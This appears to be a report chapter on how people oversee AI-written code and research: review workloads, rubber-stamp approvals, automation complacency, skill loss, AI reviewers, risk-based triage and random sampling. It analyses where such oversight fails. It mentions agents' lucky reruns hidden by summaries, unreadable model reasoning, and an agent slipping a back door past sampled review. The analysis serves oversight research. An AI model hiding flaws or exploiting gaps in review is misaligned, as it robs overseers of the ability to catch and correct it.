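Somebody also has to read the records. Lee and colleagues' agents took about 14 hours per paper, and many agents can run at once. If a proper review takes an expert two days, one person would need 270 working days, or more than a year, to review all 135 papers. AI judges can do part of this work, and they are probably good enough to reject a paper whose numbers don't match its logs. An expert will still have to judge whether the experiments in the papers that pass support their conclusions.

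## People reviewing AI-written code

Software companies already have more AI-written code than their staff can comfortably read. Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reads, comments on and approves before anyone merges it. Reviewers look for bugs and learn how the system they work on is changing. AI agents can multiply the number of changes without giving anyone more time to read them.

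### Thirty minutes or six

Suppose a team has ten reviewers who can each spend two hours a day on review, or 1,200 minutes in total. If the team receives 40 changes a day, each change gets 30 minutes. If agents raise the number to 200, each gets six. Even if the code is no harder to understand than before, six minutes is only enough for small changes.

A narrow optimizer can produce far more code than this without causing the problem, because its evaluator discards nearly all of it. If the team runs searches on 40 problems and each search tries 5,000 programs, the evaluators score 200,000 programs and people receive 40 winners, with half an hour to review each. A coding agent may also test and discard some drafts, but it normally submits every finished change for approval.

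Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. Agents wrote about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. That is about 670 lines per pull request and over 2,300 lines per engineer per day. The team made human review optional and left almost all reviewing to other agents.

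The industry disagrees about whether people should review AI-written code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company StrongDM's instruction to its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Guidelines from the operating system project Debian and the security organization OWASP require human review of every pull request.

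### Silent approvals

The best data come from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

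| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

These figures measure silent approvals, from which rubber-stamping is only inferred. A reviewer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong also leaves no comment, and the figures don't include reading time. Comments may also have become a worse guide to attention. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked their activities by how much time each took, and writing feedback ranked lower for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones.

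Still, some rubber-stamping seems likely. The median reviewer at the company kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If people had read the extra changes as carefully as before, they would probably have found more to say, unless the AI reviewers had already made the same points. AI-written changes did take about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to merging, which could mean people read them more carefully, but that period includes waiting as well as reading.

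Bugs don't seem to have escaped review more often, at least in the short term. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no clear sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes. They acknowledge that these measures are rough. A team undoes a change only after noticing a problem, and code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years. The AI reviewers may also have caught much of what human reviewers used to catch.

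Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that in popular open-source projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people visibly took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. Overall, 61% of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests in the study had no recorded review, but this seems to reflect which projects use agents more than how people treat agents' code. About a quarter of human comments on agents' code were instructions to an agent, such as to fix something, compared with under 2% on human code.

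Project teams also seem to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, but only 25% of their bug fixes. The overall share of agents' changes that went unreviewed was falling.

### When the author doesn't understand it either

AI companies publish less about their own reviews, but what they publish suggests the same pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose 51% in a year and the amount of code in each change roughly doubled, which implies about three times as much code per developer. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Anthropic reports in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that code output per engineer tripled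 in a year and that review became a bottleneck. Before the company introduced an AI reviewer, only 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments.

Code reviewers at OpenAI can no longer safely assume that the author of a change understands it. Before agents, a hasty reviewer could at least hope so, because somebody had written the code. Emma Tang, who heads a data infrastructure team there, told the publication Every that her team's pull requests had increased five- to tenfold in a year. Some come from colleagues who use agents to write programs for a data system they don't know. When something breaks, the author often can't help, so Tang's team has to work out what the code was supposed to do.

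*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers, which suggests that doubts about understanding AI-written code are common. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, and confidence is a poor measure of understanding, so the exact figure doesn't mean much.

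### Watching a system that is usually right

Reviewers may stop paying attention even when they have enough time. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that people stop double-checking once the first few results are correct. He cites Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of research on automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully than its failures require.

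In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do some jobs by hand in a simulated cockpit while an automated system watched for engine faults. The volunteers had to step in when the system missed one. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than people whose system kept switching between more and less reliable. When watching for faults was the only job, people did it well in both conditions.

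Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They also describe automation bias, in which people follow a computer's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the computer didn't flag it.

Code reviewers seem to be in a bad position on both counts, since most have their own work to do and the agents they check are usually right. If an AI reviewer has already checked a change and found no problems, that may reassure them further. But these experiments didn't involve reading programs, which takes more active thought than watching a display, so the effect on code review could be larger or smaller.

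### Losing the skill to check

Paying attention doesn't help a reviewer who can't recognize a mistake. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and on interviews with 53 of them. Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, and they preferred to delegate tasks whose results were easy to check.

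Trust in Claude tended to grow with use. One engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which he had first used only on unfamiliar routes and now follows on his daily commute. He said that if Google Maps suggests another way, he will "just trust that it considered all options".

Several people worried that they were losing the knowledge they needed to check Claude's code. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code but learns how the whole system works. Claude often goes straight to the bug, so the person using it may not learn the system. Anthropic calls this the paradox of supervision, because people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by using it. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", with a problem that only someone with experience would have seen.

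Other staff disagreed. One thought that lost skills would come back if he ever needed them, and another said that trying ideas faster had helped him learn. Some occasionally solve a problem without AI to maintain their skills. The study can't settle this disagreement because it relied on people's own accounts of their skills and didn't include tests. The answers also weren't anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to respond.

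The staff were using much weaker models then. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In the same piece, one employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### A trial with a quiz

Anthropic tested understanding in a randomized trial. It recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. After a warm-up, they had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half learned from a short tutorial, and the other half also had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

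The AI group scored 50% on average and the group that coded by hand scored 67%, a difference that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.01). The biggest gap was on debugging questions, which come closest to what a reviewer does. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been chance.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

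| Way of using AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Left all the coding to AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two but eventually left all the coding to AI | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
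| Repeatedly had AI find or fix the bugs | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People who used AI to understand the code learned about as much as those who worked by hand, but the 86% figure comes from only two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the better scores may partly reflect who was more curious or already more skilled. Telling everyone to ask follow-up questions might not raise scores to the same level.

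The trial tested whether beginners learn a new skill, while the paradox of supervision is mainly about experienced people losing a skill they already have. The quiz also came immediately after the task, so it is weak evidence about long-term learning. But companies need a supply of new reviewers, and the results suggest that junior engineers who let AI do their work may not become good ones. They may also learn less from reviewing code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, half of the developers said code review had become less valuable for learning new approaches, and 28% disagreed.

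### Ten thousand words into one

Lermen extends the problem of volume from code to research. He imagines 10,000 automated researchers that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or about 10¹² tokens a day in total. A token is roughly a word. If 1,000 people each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, together they would read about 10⁸ words a day on average, so the agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read.

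People need summaries to keep up. At this ratio of 10,000 to one, an automated overseer would have to reduce a 90,000-word book to nine words. Global AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, and Lermen calculates that the ratio will reach about a million to one by 2030 if the number of agents grows at the same rate.

By Lermen's figures, a single agent writes about 1,000 times as much as one full-time reader can read. An agent that spends much of its time waiting for experiments would write less, but even a hundredth of this output would be ten times what the reader could read. The problem therefore arises even without thousands of agents. Lermen cites Anthropic's weak-to-strong study as already running thousands at once, but its main experiment used nine.

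Nobody knows everything a human researcher thinks, either. Much of an agent's output is failed attempts and repetition, which a good summary can leave out. But it has to include what a supervisor needs to know. A summary that left out the lucky reruns of Epoch's agents, for example, would have misled people even if every sentence was true. Mathematicians already rely on short expositions, although AI now proves results faster than people can explain them.

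People therefore have to trust the overseer that writes the summary. Lermen points out that building a reliable, aligned overseer is itself a goal of alignment research, so people can't assume they will have one. He also worries that future models may do more of their reasoning in a form that people and monitors can't read.

### Catching errors without reading everything

If companies can use AI reviewers to find bad changes, they don't need to summarize every change. After Anthropic introduced an AI reviewer, the share of its pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A person still has to approve each change. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average. Anthropic says engineers mark fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect.

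AI reviewers find bugs that people miss, but they would not have prevented most of the incidents in two companies' tests. Anthropic calculated that an AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The software company Datadog ran a similar test with OpenAI's Codex, which OpenAI describes in a customer story. People had approved the faulty changes, and Datadog's engineers judged that Codex's feedback would have made a difference in about 22% of the incidents they examined. But the engineers already knew which changes had gone wrong, and a warning is easier to appreciate in hindsight.

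AI review also doesn't seem to solve reviewers' shortage of time. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026 and found that those who used AI for review didn't report less trouble keeping up. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded teams may have been the most eager to adopt AI review.

Venkat Venkataramani, who runs infrastructure engineering at OpenAI, wants code to pass many checks in a row and told Every that ten filters would produce "clean water". If each filter caught half of the bugs that reached it, fewer than one in a thousand would get through all ten. The approach works only if the filters tend to miss different bugs. If the same model writes the code and runs most of the filters, one misunderstanding of the task could pass through all of them.

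Tests can filter code without relying on a model's judgment. Lopopolo's team turned its rules about structure, such as which parts of the program may use which others, into automatic checks. Agents also record a video of a bug and another of the fix. These checks apply to every change without taking up human time, but people still have to think of what to test, as they did with the C compiler's test suite.

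### Choosing what to read

Meta uses a system called RADAR to reserve human review for the code changes that need it most. RADAR applies fixed rules and a model that estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident. An AI reviewer then has to classify every part of the change as a safe type, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If the change also passes the remaining checks, it can be merged without a person reading it. By default, only the least risky 5% of human-written changes qualify, but for some trusted automated sources, the least risky half can qualify.

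RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Their incident rate is a fiftieth of the rate for other changes, and people undo them a third as often. Adams and colleagues present this as evidence that the system is safe. It probably is fairly safe, but the comparison exaggerates how well the review works, because RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway. In Meta's example, a risk threshold flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Sorting alone would then give the other 90% about a thirteenth of the flagged changes' incident rate.

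Random sampling avoids this problem. With 200 changes a day, the ten reviewers from the earlier example could spend the full 30 minutes on each of 40 of them. If 5% of changes contain a serious bug, the reviewers would examine about two of the ten buggy changes each day and the other eight would get through. Sampling is therefore much better for measuring how common bugs are than for catching them. After five days, the team would have read 200 changes and could estimate the bug rate to within about three percentage points, if half an hour is long enough to spot the bugs.

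The team could use that estimate, which is close to the defect measure that Chan and colleagues proposed for the oversight gap, to judge whether its other checks were working. The reviewers would also know a fifth of the changes well rather than all of them slightly. But sampling offers little protection against a rare disaster. If an agent hid a back door in one change, the team would have an 80% chance of not reading that change.

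### Fewer errors or more understanding

Most of the evidence for these methods is about errors. Anthropic, Datadog and Meta report comments, bugs and incidents, but not whether their engineers can predict what the merged code will do.

An AI reviewer can sometimes improve understanding too. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it, though the problem was obvious once the AI reviewer pointed it out. A person who reads such a comment learns something about the system, but if a second agent reads it and fixes the bug, as on Lopopolo's team, the code improves just as much without anyone learning from it.

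People may be trading one kind of understanding for another. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers agreed that their reviews had moved towards higher-level concerns like design and intent. More than half said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. That could be a good trade, since someone who knows what a system is for and how its parts fit together may not need to know every line.

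Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, suggests that companies may have been using code review to solve the wrong problems. If a team mainly wants to understand its system, discussing the design before anyone writes code might well help more than reading the code afterward. But more of the surveyed developers agreed than disagreed that code authors now discuss designs with them less in advance. Agents can build a prototype so quickly that teams often don't discuss the design until the code is ready for review.

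### Overload from optimizers

A team that used only narrow optimizers could face the same overload if it ran enough of them. Two hundred searches a day would produce 200 winners, and the ten reviewers would again have six minutes for each. Sakana AI had a similar problem with its 17,000 kernels.

Unlike a team reviewing AI-written code, a team directing a narrow research optimizer can study its evaluator instead of reading every winning result. Meta does something similar with programs that make the same kind of edit throughout its code, such as replacing an outdated command. Engineers approve the program once, and its edits can then skip individual AI review. If a language model writes the edits, Meta evaluates each one separately, because the model may do something different every time.

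An optimizer falls between these two cases. Its evaluator stays the same, but each winner is new code and may exploit a fault in the evaluator that no earlier winner exploited. Studying the evaluator also saves little time if each of the 200 problems needs its own, because people would then have 200 evaluators to check. If they asked agents to write the evaluators, they would be reviewing AI-written code again.
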